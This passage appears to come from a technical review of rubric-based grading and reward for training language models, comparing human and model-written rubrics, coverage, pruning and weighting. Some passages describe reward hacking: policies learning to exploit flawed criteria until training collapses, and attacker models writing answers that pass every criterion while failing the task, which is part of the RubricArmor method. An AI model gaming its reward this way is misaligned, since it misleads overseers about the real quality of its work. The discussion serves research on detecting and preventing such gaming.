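*RubricBench* reports a much larger difference between human and model-written rubrics than the HealthBench training runs do. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators each wrote a rubric from the instruction alone. A senior reviewer merged the two and kept only the consensus criteria, usually four to six per prompt. The same judge compared the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric.

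| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

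Judges scored between 22 and 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. RubricBench keeps only hard pairs, and in many of them the worse response looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Other pairs have complicated instructions, or faulty reasoning behind a plausible conclusion.

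One user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing, ask for it and avoid guessing. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, whatever rate the response assumes. The judge accepts a response that asks for the rate and rejects one that assumes 3% when it uses the human rubric, and does the opposite when it uses the model-written one.

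Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt.

The comparison favours the human rubrics in one respect, since two annotators and a reviewer worked on each one. RubricBench also calls a model-written criterion "hallucinated" if it matches nothing in the human rubric, and 54% to 76% of model-written criteria fit that definition, depending on the method. Some of these may have been reasonable criteria that the reviewer had removed from the human rubric for lack of consensus. Neither point explains why the judges chose the right response so much more often with the human rubrics.

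### Why the gap need not appear in training

Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing rubrics written under different conditions. The models in RubricBench wrote theirs without reference answers, so the comparable HealthBench result is 32.0%, against 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. The gap in training is therefore 2.8 points, not zero, but still far smaller than 27.

In RubricBench, one missing criterion can reverse the verdict on a pair, which then counts as a complete error. But a rubric that misses the decisive point in a deliberately misleading pair may still rank ordinary responses correctly. In training, the responses to a prompt all come from the same policy, and nobody has selected them to mislead the judge. If all 16 responses in a group omit rest breaks from a walking tour, adding a criterion about rest breaks wouldn't change their ranking, because they would all fail it.

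Training also combines many small updates, so a rubric with half of the right criteria can still push the policy in a useful direction, and unrelated errors on different prompts partly cancel out. In the HealthBench runs, the judge could also make up for a poor rubric because it gave one overall rating, which could reflect faults that no criterion mentioned.

*Rubricon* offers some evidence that imperfect rubrics can still train a model. Its method has a model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. Tkachenko and colleagues used rubrics GPT-5.1 wrote this way to rank responses from eight models, and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The correlation averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings, and was only 0.388 on HealthBench.

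Training Qwen3.5-9B on such rubrics nevertheless raised its score on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts, graded against physicians' criteria, by a relative 20.5%. Tkachenko and colleagues compared this run with training on another method's model-written rubrics, not on the physicians' own, so the result doesn't show how much the weak correlation limited the gain.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If model-written rubrics regularly reward a confident calculation when the user has left out a necessary figure, training will teach the policy to guess. An average score on a medical benchmark could easily miss this. Similar training scores are therefore weak evidence that two sets of rubrics teach the same behaviour.

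### Changing only the source of the rubrics

Mei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with rubrics from different sources. Some runs used the rubrics that came with the prompts, and others used rubrics that GPT-5 or Gemini wrote after a search. In another series, the model researched and wrote its own rubrics, trained on them, and repeated the process. The table gives two averages of the published scores, one over three benchmarks for search and research and one over three multiple-choice tests.

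| Source of rubrics | Search and research | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Supplied with the prompts | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy itself, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy itself, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

On search and research, the supplied rubrics and those from the two larger models did equally well, as far as scores based on at most 400 questions per benchmark can show. The policy's own rubrics helped less on those tasks but gave the best multiple-choice results. The third-round policy had trained for three times as long, but a fresh model trained only on the third-round rubrics did about as well.

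The supplied rubrics came from mixed sources, so this is not a test of experts against models. Only 200 of the 1,000 prompts came from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. Another 400 came from RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, where GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them, and 300 came from ResearchQA, which bases its criteria on survey articles. GPT-5's criteria averaged 4.8 words and the supplied ones 26.7, so the length of the criteria, as well as their origin, may have affected the results.

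Mei and colleagues also found a limit to self-written rubrics. When they continued the process with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on search and research fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. The policy from each round writes the rubrics for the next round, so a policy that has learned to exploit flawed criteria then writes worse ones.

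### How experts write criteria for ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues argue that humans should write the criteria, and they describe a procedure for testing each criterion before training. The writer reads several model responses, restates the user's intent and drafts a criterion. The writer then grades a reference response by hand and checks whether the judge gives the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the writer looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it.

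One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then agreed.

Next, the author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the poem, this could mean adding a line full of alliteration. This step is necessary because a judge that approved everything would match the author's verdict on any response that met the criterion. Finally, a second expert reviews the rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

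Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with such rubrics. On held-out prompts, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, nearly matching the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large without this training. The trained model also improved on two benchmarks by other authors, by 8.4 points to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and by 10.1 points to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. These gains are better evidence that it had learned something general. All the training prompts were single messages, but the largest gain was in remembering instructions over a conversation, where the MultiChallenge score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

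These figures come from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. More importantly, Mehta and colleagues didn't train the same model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. They mention that another project, RIFL, gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with synthetic rubrics, but call that comparison only suggestive because the two projects used different base models and training methods. Their employer, Surge AI, sells expert-made data and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

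The results show that carefully written human rubrics can train a small model well, but they don't rule out that a model could have written equally useful ones. Some of the benefit may come from testing each criterion on the judge, and a developer could run the same test on model-written criteria. A careful reader can check a poem for alliteration without being a specialist.

### How far do experts agree on the criteria?

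PRBench and ProfBench both had experts check other experts' criteria, and their figures seem to conflict. In PRBench, independent experts reviewed each criterion in the final rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of them. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

The PRBench check came after a second expert had reviewed and edited the rubrics and an automatic test had looked for criteria that were vague or not self-contained. The ProfBench figure instead counts requests for changes during drafting. A reviewer can also ask for better wording without objecting to what the criterion requires. Experts in ProfBench agreed closely on whether a response met a criterion, so most of the difficulty was in writing the criteria rather than applying them.

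Neither figure shows whether two experts would independently write the same rubric. Approving a criterion is easier than thinking of it, and an expert who accepts every item on a list may still believe something is missing. Experts can also agree on an item but disagree about its importance, as TREC's assessors did when they labeled nuggets "vital" or "okay".

PRBench tried to reduce such disagreements in advance. It encouraged experts to state the relevant jurisdiction in their prompts, because the right answer to a legal question often depends on it. Experts also had to place each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, before choosing its numerical weight.

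Experts can also write poor criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of their experiments after finding vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. They still recommend that experts review and improve model-written rubrics, which they say takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

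## How much must a rubric cover?

Coverage is how much of what matters in a response a rubric's criteria capture. Nobody has a complete list of what matters, so researchers use an expert's rubric in its place. For each expert criterion, a judge looks for a criterion in the new rubric that states the same requirement, in any wording. The share of expert criteria that find a match is the new rubric's recall. The share of its own criteria that match something in the expert's list is its precision. A weighted version of recall divides the weight of the matched expert criteria by the weight of all of them. (The benchmark ResearcherBench, as Rao and Callison-Burch describe it, uses "coverage" for a response's weighted score, which is a different thing.)

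Suppose an expert writes six criteria for the walking tour for elderly parents. One model writes ten criteria, five about resting, four about stairs and slopes, and one about a friendly tone. Another writes only five.

| Expert criterion | Weight | Matches in the list of ten | Matches in the list of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes rest breaks | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Follows a step-free route | 2 | 4 | 1 |
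| Stays under 300 words | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives walking times | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Includes a lunch stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists opening hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The list of ten covers two of the six expert criteria (33%), and the list of five covers five (83%). By weight, they cover 50% and 90%. The list of ten still has a precision of 90%, because nine of its criteria each match one of the two expert criteria it covers, so precision doesn't show the overlap among them.

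Published coverage figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), on rubrics for financial research, counts every expert criterion equally and requires the match to have the expected value. Rubrics that a model wrote in one step covered 32.5% to 46.4% of the expert criteria on three finance benchmarks. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) has a judge rate the whole list's recall and precision from 0 to 10, ignoring how finely each list divides the same concerns. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was around 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other.

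They also tested whether this overlap carries over to scores. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer to pass every criterion in a model-written rubric. With Opus-5's rubrics, the edited answers gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed. With two other models' rubrics, the gain was not significantly above zero. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail the model-written criteria, the answers lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had met. On these questions, the generated rubrics were much better for detecting damage to an answer than for improving one.

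The training runs in which model-written rubrics raised scores on physicians' criteria do not necessarily contradict this. Those runs started from small models, whose answers probably lacked many of the obvious points that both kinds of rubric contain. A strong model's answer already has those points, and what it still lacks is harder for a rubric-writing model to name.

### The coverage–selection gap

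A model-written rubric can lack a criterion because the model never came up with it, or because the model came up with it but left it out. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measured the two causes separately. Its tasks come from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which the legal AI company Harvey released with more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 expert-written criteria. In each task, an agent receives an instruction and a client's documents and must produce a piece of legal work.

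Karkehabadi and colleagues used 20 review and analysis tasks, mostly due diligence (checking a company or supplier before a deal). They developed their method on 16 and tested it on the other four. Each test task has 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria. One test task is a memo about a vendor, and one of its 73 criteria requires the summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

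GPT-5.6-sol wrote candidate criteria in five ways. It wrote some freely from the instruction and documents, in four separate runs. It also went through the contracts provision by provision, followed each entity across the documents, and checked whether the finished work should reflect stated facts. In a last pass, it restored amounts, dates and clause references missing from earlier criteria. With duplicates removed, each task had 336 to 478 candidates, and these covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average.

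A pool of 400 criteria is too large to grade with, so a method has to select some of them. Karkehabadi and colleagues scored each candidate criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so a requirement that the model wrote many times ranks high. This method doesn't use the expert rubric. For comparison, they ran a greedy diagnostic that does, repeatedly picking the candidate that matches the most expert criteria not yet matched. The diagnostic is useless in practice, since anyone with the expert rubric doesn't need a generated one, but it shows how good a selection the pool allows.

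| Criteria selected | Recall, ranked without the expert rubric | Recall, greedy diagnostic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% | 36.8 |
| 20 | 14.4% | 66.2% | 51.8 |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 52.7 |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% | 34.5 |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% | 15.4 |

The top 60 criteria in the ranked list miss 65.1% of the expert criteria. The model never generated 12.4% of the expert criteria, and another 52.7% were in the pool but ranked too low. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore see selection as the main difficulty, since it accounts for about four-fifths of the missing coverage. Generating more criteria in the same way raised recall by at most 1.5 points, while each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points.

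The ranking fails for the same reason as the list of ten for the walking tour. A candidate with many near neighbours tends to score high, and so do those neighbours, so the top of the list fills up with versions of one requirement. A rare requirement ranks low even if no other candidate covers it. Karkehabadi and colleagues also tried having a language model prune the pool, either by judging each candidate on its own or by choosing a representative from each cluster. Both methods lowered F1 by 9.8 points, whereas discarding the 30% of candidates with the lowest similarity scores raised it by 6.6.

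The gap partly reflects how weak this ranking is. Karkehabadi and colleagues recommend methods that judge each candidate by what it adds to those already chosen, but they did not test one. When they asked the same model for a rubric in a single call, it recovered 78.2% of the expert criteria, averaged over the three task types. That is more than twice the recall of the 60 ranked criteria, although the lists may differ in length. A model that writes a whole rubric at once seems to avoid much of the repetition.

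The greedy figures also look too high. Ten candidates recover 44.5% of the criteria in expert rubrics that average 62 each, so a candidate matches nearly three expert criteria on average. Either the candidates are broad or the matching is lenient. The model that wrote the candidates also judged the matches, and no human checked them. The candidates may also have been unusually easy to generate, because the method's designers had studied 16 expert rubrics of the same kind. There were only four test tasks, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

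### How a poor answer passes every criterion

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a poor answer can get full marks. In the first example, the response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so a criterion is missing. In the second, the response explains convergence wrongly and still passes, because the criterion on the definition is underspecified and doesn't state what convergence means. Recall can hide this flaw, since a lenient judge may match "defines convergence" to an expert criterion that spells out the definition.

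Adding criteria to a rubric can't close every gap in advance. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true measure of quality is uncorrelated with the rubric's scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that faults are especially hard to list. It is more practical to look for a poor answer that passes, then change the rubric so that the answer fails.

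RubricArmor, the system that Yang and colleagues built, tests and repairs the rubric in a loop before training begins. An attacker model reads the task and the rubric and writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task. The attack succeeds only if the judge passes the answer on every criterion and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria remain. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

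Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by measuring how often the better of two responses got the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. They also removed parts of the attack.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the prompt | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer that satisfies the rubric, without a deliberate or confirmed defect | 72.80% |
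| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric in the abstract helped little. The full method gained 7 points, more than the two partial versions combined. On the JudgeBench test sets, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% while the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the improvement came from the quality of the criteria rather than their number.

The gain was much smaller with some other models. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, accuracy on JudgeBench rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. The same model also serves as attacker, second judge and repairer, so the rubric probably won't cover a fault that the model fails to detect.

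The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 everyday prompts and tested it on the hard subset of HealthBench. Its average score across the five axes rose from 28.9% to 29.6% with directly written rubrics, and to 32.2% with repaired ones. The training did not use physicians' criteria, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to satisfy the rubrics it was trained on.

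### Adding and pruning in Rubricon

Rubricon, a method by Tkachenko and colleagues, starts from the best of five draft rubrics and adds criteria in four steps. It first takes criteria from the rejected drafts, and then checks that each explicit requirement in the prompt has a criterion. In the third step, called negative probing, a model writes deliberately poor answers, a reviewer lists their defects, and the model writes criteria for any defect that the rubric misses. In the fourth, called completeness probing, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy the entire rubric, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

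In the pruning step, Rubricon removes a criterion if a weak model's pass rate on it is more than 10 percentage points higher than a strong model's. It also removes a criterion if another model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. The table shows the correlation with rankings from expert rubrics after each step of the first round, averaged over four benchmarks.

| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Correlation |
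|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Adding from the other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Checking the prompt's requirements | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Probing with poor answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Probing for omissions | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

The first two additions lengthened the rubric by four criteria without improving it. Both steps that start from a written answer helped, as in RubricArmor. Pruning then removed about four criteria and raised the correlation again. A second round brought it to 0.428, with 32.3 criteria. Simply merging all five drafts produced about three times as many criteria (103.2) but a slightly lower correlation of 0.402.

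Tkachenko and colleagues measured the steps in sequence rather than removing each one separately, so a step's apparent effect may depend on its place in the order. The effects also vary by benchmark. On ACE, a set of 80 consumer tasks, the first pruning lowered the correlation from 0.376 to 0.354, though that change is smaller than the standard error.

One of their examples is a message about a friend who has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and difficulty breathing. The draft rubric had 19 criteria, and its scores had a correlation of 0.613 with the physicians' ranking of eight responses. Adding four criteria from other drafts, including one against inventing a medical history for the friend, reduced the correlation to 0.420. Pruning raised it to 0.925. The removed criteria included "does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home" and a similar one about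 over-the-counter medicines. An answer that says almost nothing would pass both. Eight responses to one question are too few to prove much, but the example shows how criteria that look sensible can make a rubric agree less with physicians.

### Splitting broad criteria and removing overlap

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses criteria that are too broad to distinguish between responses. In its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a model writes a first rubric from the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. One filter then discards any criterion that favours a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, and another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process continues until the filters have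 rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

GPT-4o judged 350 JudgeBench pairs with 55.6% accuracy without a rubric. When it wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%. Accuracy was 66.8% when GPT-4o saw sample responses before writing the rubric, and 70.0% when the criteria were also decomposed, filtered and weighted equally. Training with the full method raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary rubrics based on sample responses.

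The overlap filter is there because a weighted sum counts a repeated requirement each time it appears. A walking tour that has rest breaks and a step-free route but fails the expert's other four criteria earns only 5 of the expert's 10 points, yet it meets nine of the ten criteria in the longer list. A tour that lacks only rest breaks earns 7 points from the expert but meets just four of the ten, so the overlap reverses the ranking. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case about longer hours, in which an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

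*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) considers a criterion redundant if removing it changes only the distribution of points, and not what the rubric evaluates. Related criteria can still be distinct. For example, "valid JSON" and "has the required keys" test different things, even though a response can hardly pass the second without passing the first.

Expert rubrics overlap too. Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit answers so that each failed one of the physicians' criteria. In 53% of cases, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed from pass to fail. For edits that made an answer pass a criterion, the figure was 29%. Some of these pairs are probably dependent, like the JSON ones, rather than repeats.

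Removing overlap automatically is difficult. Tkachenko and colleagues had language models flag duplicates several times. Removing everything flagged at least once took out distinct criteria, while removing only what was flagged every time left duplicates behind. *Many Voices, One Reward* deletes only exact duplicates, because similar criteria from several roles may indicate that a requirement is important. An explicit weight would reflect that importance more predictably than an accidental number of copies. Copies also interfere with *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a training method that leaves out random criteria to reduce reward hacking. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a one-half chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. To avoid this, the method can group similar criteria and drop them together.

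Shen and colleagues handle the remaining overlap by adjusting the weights. They measure how verdicts on different criteria correlate across responses, and give correlated criteria less weight. This method needs no human labels and raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%, although weights proposed by a language model did nearly as well, at 72.4%.

### When more criteria stop helping

Shen and colleagues also derive a limit on what extra criteria can contribute. Suppose a rubric has m criteria with equal weights. Each leans towards the better of two responses with strength μ, its errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ. The probability that the rubric picks the worse response is then at most

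exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The last fraction is the effective number of criteria. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the fraction equals m, so every useful criterion lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.2, five criteria count as 2.8 independent ones, ten as 3.6, twenty as 4.2 and a hundred as 4.8, and the effective number always stays below 5. Real criteria differ in strength and correlation, but the formula shows why a long list of similar criteria is little better than a short one.

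Their experiments support this. When they let the process continue until the filters had rejected 20 proposals instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. With the weights that correct for correlation, it barely changed (73.3% and 73.1%). Asking for more criteria may not produce different ones. *ARCO* (2026), which writes criteria for each step of an agent's work, shows a case where a request for seven criteria returned seven identical ones.

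More criteria can still help if they are different enough. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), accuracy at judging multimodal output rose from 69.8% with one criterion to 74.4% with 20. The first four added criteria contributed only 0.4 points of that gain, so no single stopping point suits every rubric.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria by asking a model what distinguishes two responses that already score well. The added criteria improved the trained model only when the compared responses were strong. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on medical prompts, scored 0.300 on HealthBench with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 0.291 when the rubric writer also compared two responses from a moderately good model. It scored 0.316 when the two responses came from a stronger model, and 0.351 with four pairs from a varied set of strong models.

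## How should must-have and nice-to-have criteria count?

A rubric usually combines the verdicts on its criteria into a score with a weighted sum, giving must-have criteria larger weights than nice-to-have ones. The rubric's author can set the weights, or they can come from records of which responses people preferred or from correlations between verdicts. Some methods adapt the weights during training. In experiments so far, changing the weights has made little difference, but it has mattered much more whether a response can make up for a missing must-have with points from other criteria.

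### Do importance labels help?

Gunjal and colleagues tested their importance labels by removing them. They trained the same policy on the same HealthBench prompts as in their comparison of rubric sources, using four versions of the rubrics that o3-mini had written from reference answers.

| Rubrics used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, without labels | 38.8% |
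| All criteria except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |

Training on the Essential criteria alone lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the policy seems to have learned something from the less important criteria. The policy scored 1.6 points higher without the labels. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes may be too vague or irrelevant to penalize poor responses.

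These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much HealthBench scores vary between training runs. Its error bars for GPQA-Diamond come from testing one trained model ten times, so they don't measure that variation either. An apparent repeat of the run in the last row scored 1.3 points lower. The gain from dropping the labels could therefore be due to chance, and even the benefit of the extra criteria is only moderately certain.

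The paper also doesn't state how the judge's verdicts became a reward in these four runs. Removing the labels gives every criterion the same weight in a weighted sum, but in whole-rubric scoring it only removes a word such as "Essential" from the judge's instructions. A judge can often infer without that word that a drug dose matters more than a passing remark. The paper's comparison of human and model-written rubrics used whole-rubric scoring, so these runs probably did too. If so, they provide little evidence about numerical weights.

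An experiment on mathematical reasoning also found that the less important criteria are useful. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts criteria into suggestions, pitfalls and bonuses, and assigns credit to each reasoning step separately. Average accuracy was 71.4% after training on suggestions alone, 72.0% on pitfalls alone, 70.9% on bonuses alone and 72.5% on all three. With ordinary rubric rewards, which score the whole response, the four results were lower but just as close together, between 67.7% and 69.0%.

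Letting a model choose the weights for each task has not clearly helped either. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained three models to use tools safely. Their rubrics have four dimensions: which tools the model calls, what inputs it gives them, whether its response is safe, and whether it is helpful. They compared weights that a model generated for each task with fixed weights shared between tasks. Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher and changed the score for correct tool use by between −1.0 and +0.8 points. They chose the fixed weights, which are simpler and easier to reproduce.

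Removing a whole dimension from the rubric had larger effects than changing who set the weights. Without the criteria on response safety, the safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from 84.1 to 72.1. Without the criteria on tool inputs, the safety score rose to 90.3, but the score for correct tool use fell from 79.5 to 75.7.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A criterion's influence depends on its weight and on how clearly the judge separates responses that meet it from responses that don't. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this separation the reward gain. It is the judge's average score for responses that really meet the criterion, minus the average for responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gain.

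Suppose a judge marks the bicarbonate dose criterion as met for 95% of the responses that state the right dose and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.90. The criterion on using the patient's data accurately is vaguer, so the judge might mark it as met for 80% of the responses that meet it and 50% of those that don't, a gain of 0.30. Multiplying these gains by the assigned weights of 1.0 and 0.7 gives effective weights of 0.90 and 0.21. The dose then counts more than four times as much as the patient's data, although the intended ratio was about 1.4.

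Fan and colleagues measured gains with the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, on a dataset that includes the correct verdict for every criterion. For yes/no verdicts, the average gain was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. They then rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. With the judge's raw confidence scores, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. On a second dataset, it fell from 14.9% to 12.4%.

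Rescaling does harm because it divides by the gain. When the judge barely separates good from bad responses on a criterion, the gain is small, and dividing by it magnifies the judge's random errors. Unequal gains also do harm. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when they favoured the better response, but 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore keep the judge's confidence scores but limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses. Their results concern rankings by the number of criteria met, so they don't show which criteria should count more.

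An author who chooses a weight of 0.7 over 0.6 is thus adjusting a number that the judge's behaviour may change several times over. Whole-rubric scoring avoids this adjustment by letting the judge decide how important each criterion is. Unlike a weighted sum, it also lets the judge consider the criteria together, so the judge can mark down a response that has many small merits and one fatal gap.

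### How a response makes up for a missing must-have

The bicarbonate rubric shows why that matters. Response A, from the earlier example, does everything except state the safe dose. Response B gives the formula and its result, recommends about 150 mEq over four hours, explains why treatment starts with a partial correction, and warns about going too fast. It leaves out the worked arithmetic, the patient's blood values and the remark about the base deficit. B is clearly the better response for a doctor with a patient waiting.

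A scores higher under the weighted sum. One remedy is to group the four items about the dose: the calculation, the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction, and avoiding overcorrection. The response then earns their combined 3.6 points only if it meets all four.

| Response | What it lacks | Weighted sum | Dose items grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The safe dose | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 |
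| B | Worked arithmetic, patient data, remark on base deficit | 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 | 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68 |

This is a form of gating, and it reverses the ranking without changing any criterion or weight. B would also overtake A if the dose weighed more than 1.7, the combined weight of the three items that B lacks. But a longer rubric offers more ways to win the points back. For example, 25 minor items worth 0.3 each total 7.5.

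A weighted sum also causes a problem in training, because the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, then raising pᵢ raises the expected reward at a rate of wᵢ / Σw, whatever else the response contains. A reminder to drink water may add as much reward as a correct judgement about whether the user needs an ambulance. The reminder is far easier to produce, so the policy is likely to learn it first.

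With grouping, if the criteria hold independently of each other, raising pᵢ increases the expected score at a rate equal to the group's share of the total weight multiplied by the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold. Suppose a policy meets the calculation, reason and warning criteria with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, but gives the safe dose only 30% of the time. The rate for the dose is then 0.68 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.44, compared with 0.19 in the weighted sum. The rate for the reason is 0.68 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.17, compared with 0.13. Improving on the dose now raises the expected score fastest.

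*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the same problem by modeling dependencies between criteria. A weighted sum ignores these dependencies, so a response can earn credit for explaining a partial correction that it never recommended. The paper's method, GEAR, builds a graph of the criteria for each prompt, adjusts each criterion's score to account for the criteria it depends on, and then adds up the weighted results. The graph can represent finer relations than a group of criteria that passes or fails as a whole, but a person or model has to identify the dependencies.

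### Groups of criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests grouping in training. Its method, ProRubric, divides the criteria for a prompt into two to five groups. In a rubric for urgent medical questions, for example, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, planning tests, and telling the user where to go. Let qᵢ be 1 if the response complies with criterion i, which means meeting a merit or avoiding a fault, and 0 otherwise. For group k, the group verdict Sₖ, the group weight Wₖ and the reward are

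Sₖ = Π qᵢ  Wₖ = Σ |wᵢ|  R = Σ WₖSₖ / Σ Wₖ

where the product and the first sum run over the criteria in the group. One zero makes the product zero, so a group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds.

Each group also gets a failure clause, a sentence naming a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group however good the rest of the response is. These clauses are meant to catch problems that no criterion mentions. A language model writes the groups once, before training begins, and rewrites each one as a short paragraph that ends with the failure clause. The judge returns one verdict per paragraph, so no program multiplies the qᵢ.

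One prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric sorts them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the expected examination and tests (36), and communicating clearly (20). Because a group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, explaining the causes counts twice as much as recognising the emergency. A response can no longer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others in the same group, but it can still make up for failing one group by passing others. If it fails the emergency group and passes the other three, it scores 174 / 233, or 0.75.

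The first group also shows how strict a failure clause can be. The clause voids the group if the response doesn't both recommend urgent medical evaluation and tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. A response that tells the user to go straight to hospital but doesn't warn against eating and drinking loses a quarter of the total.

### Testing the reward before training

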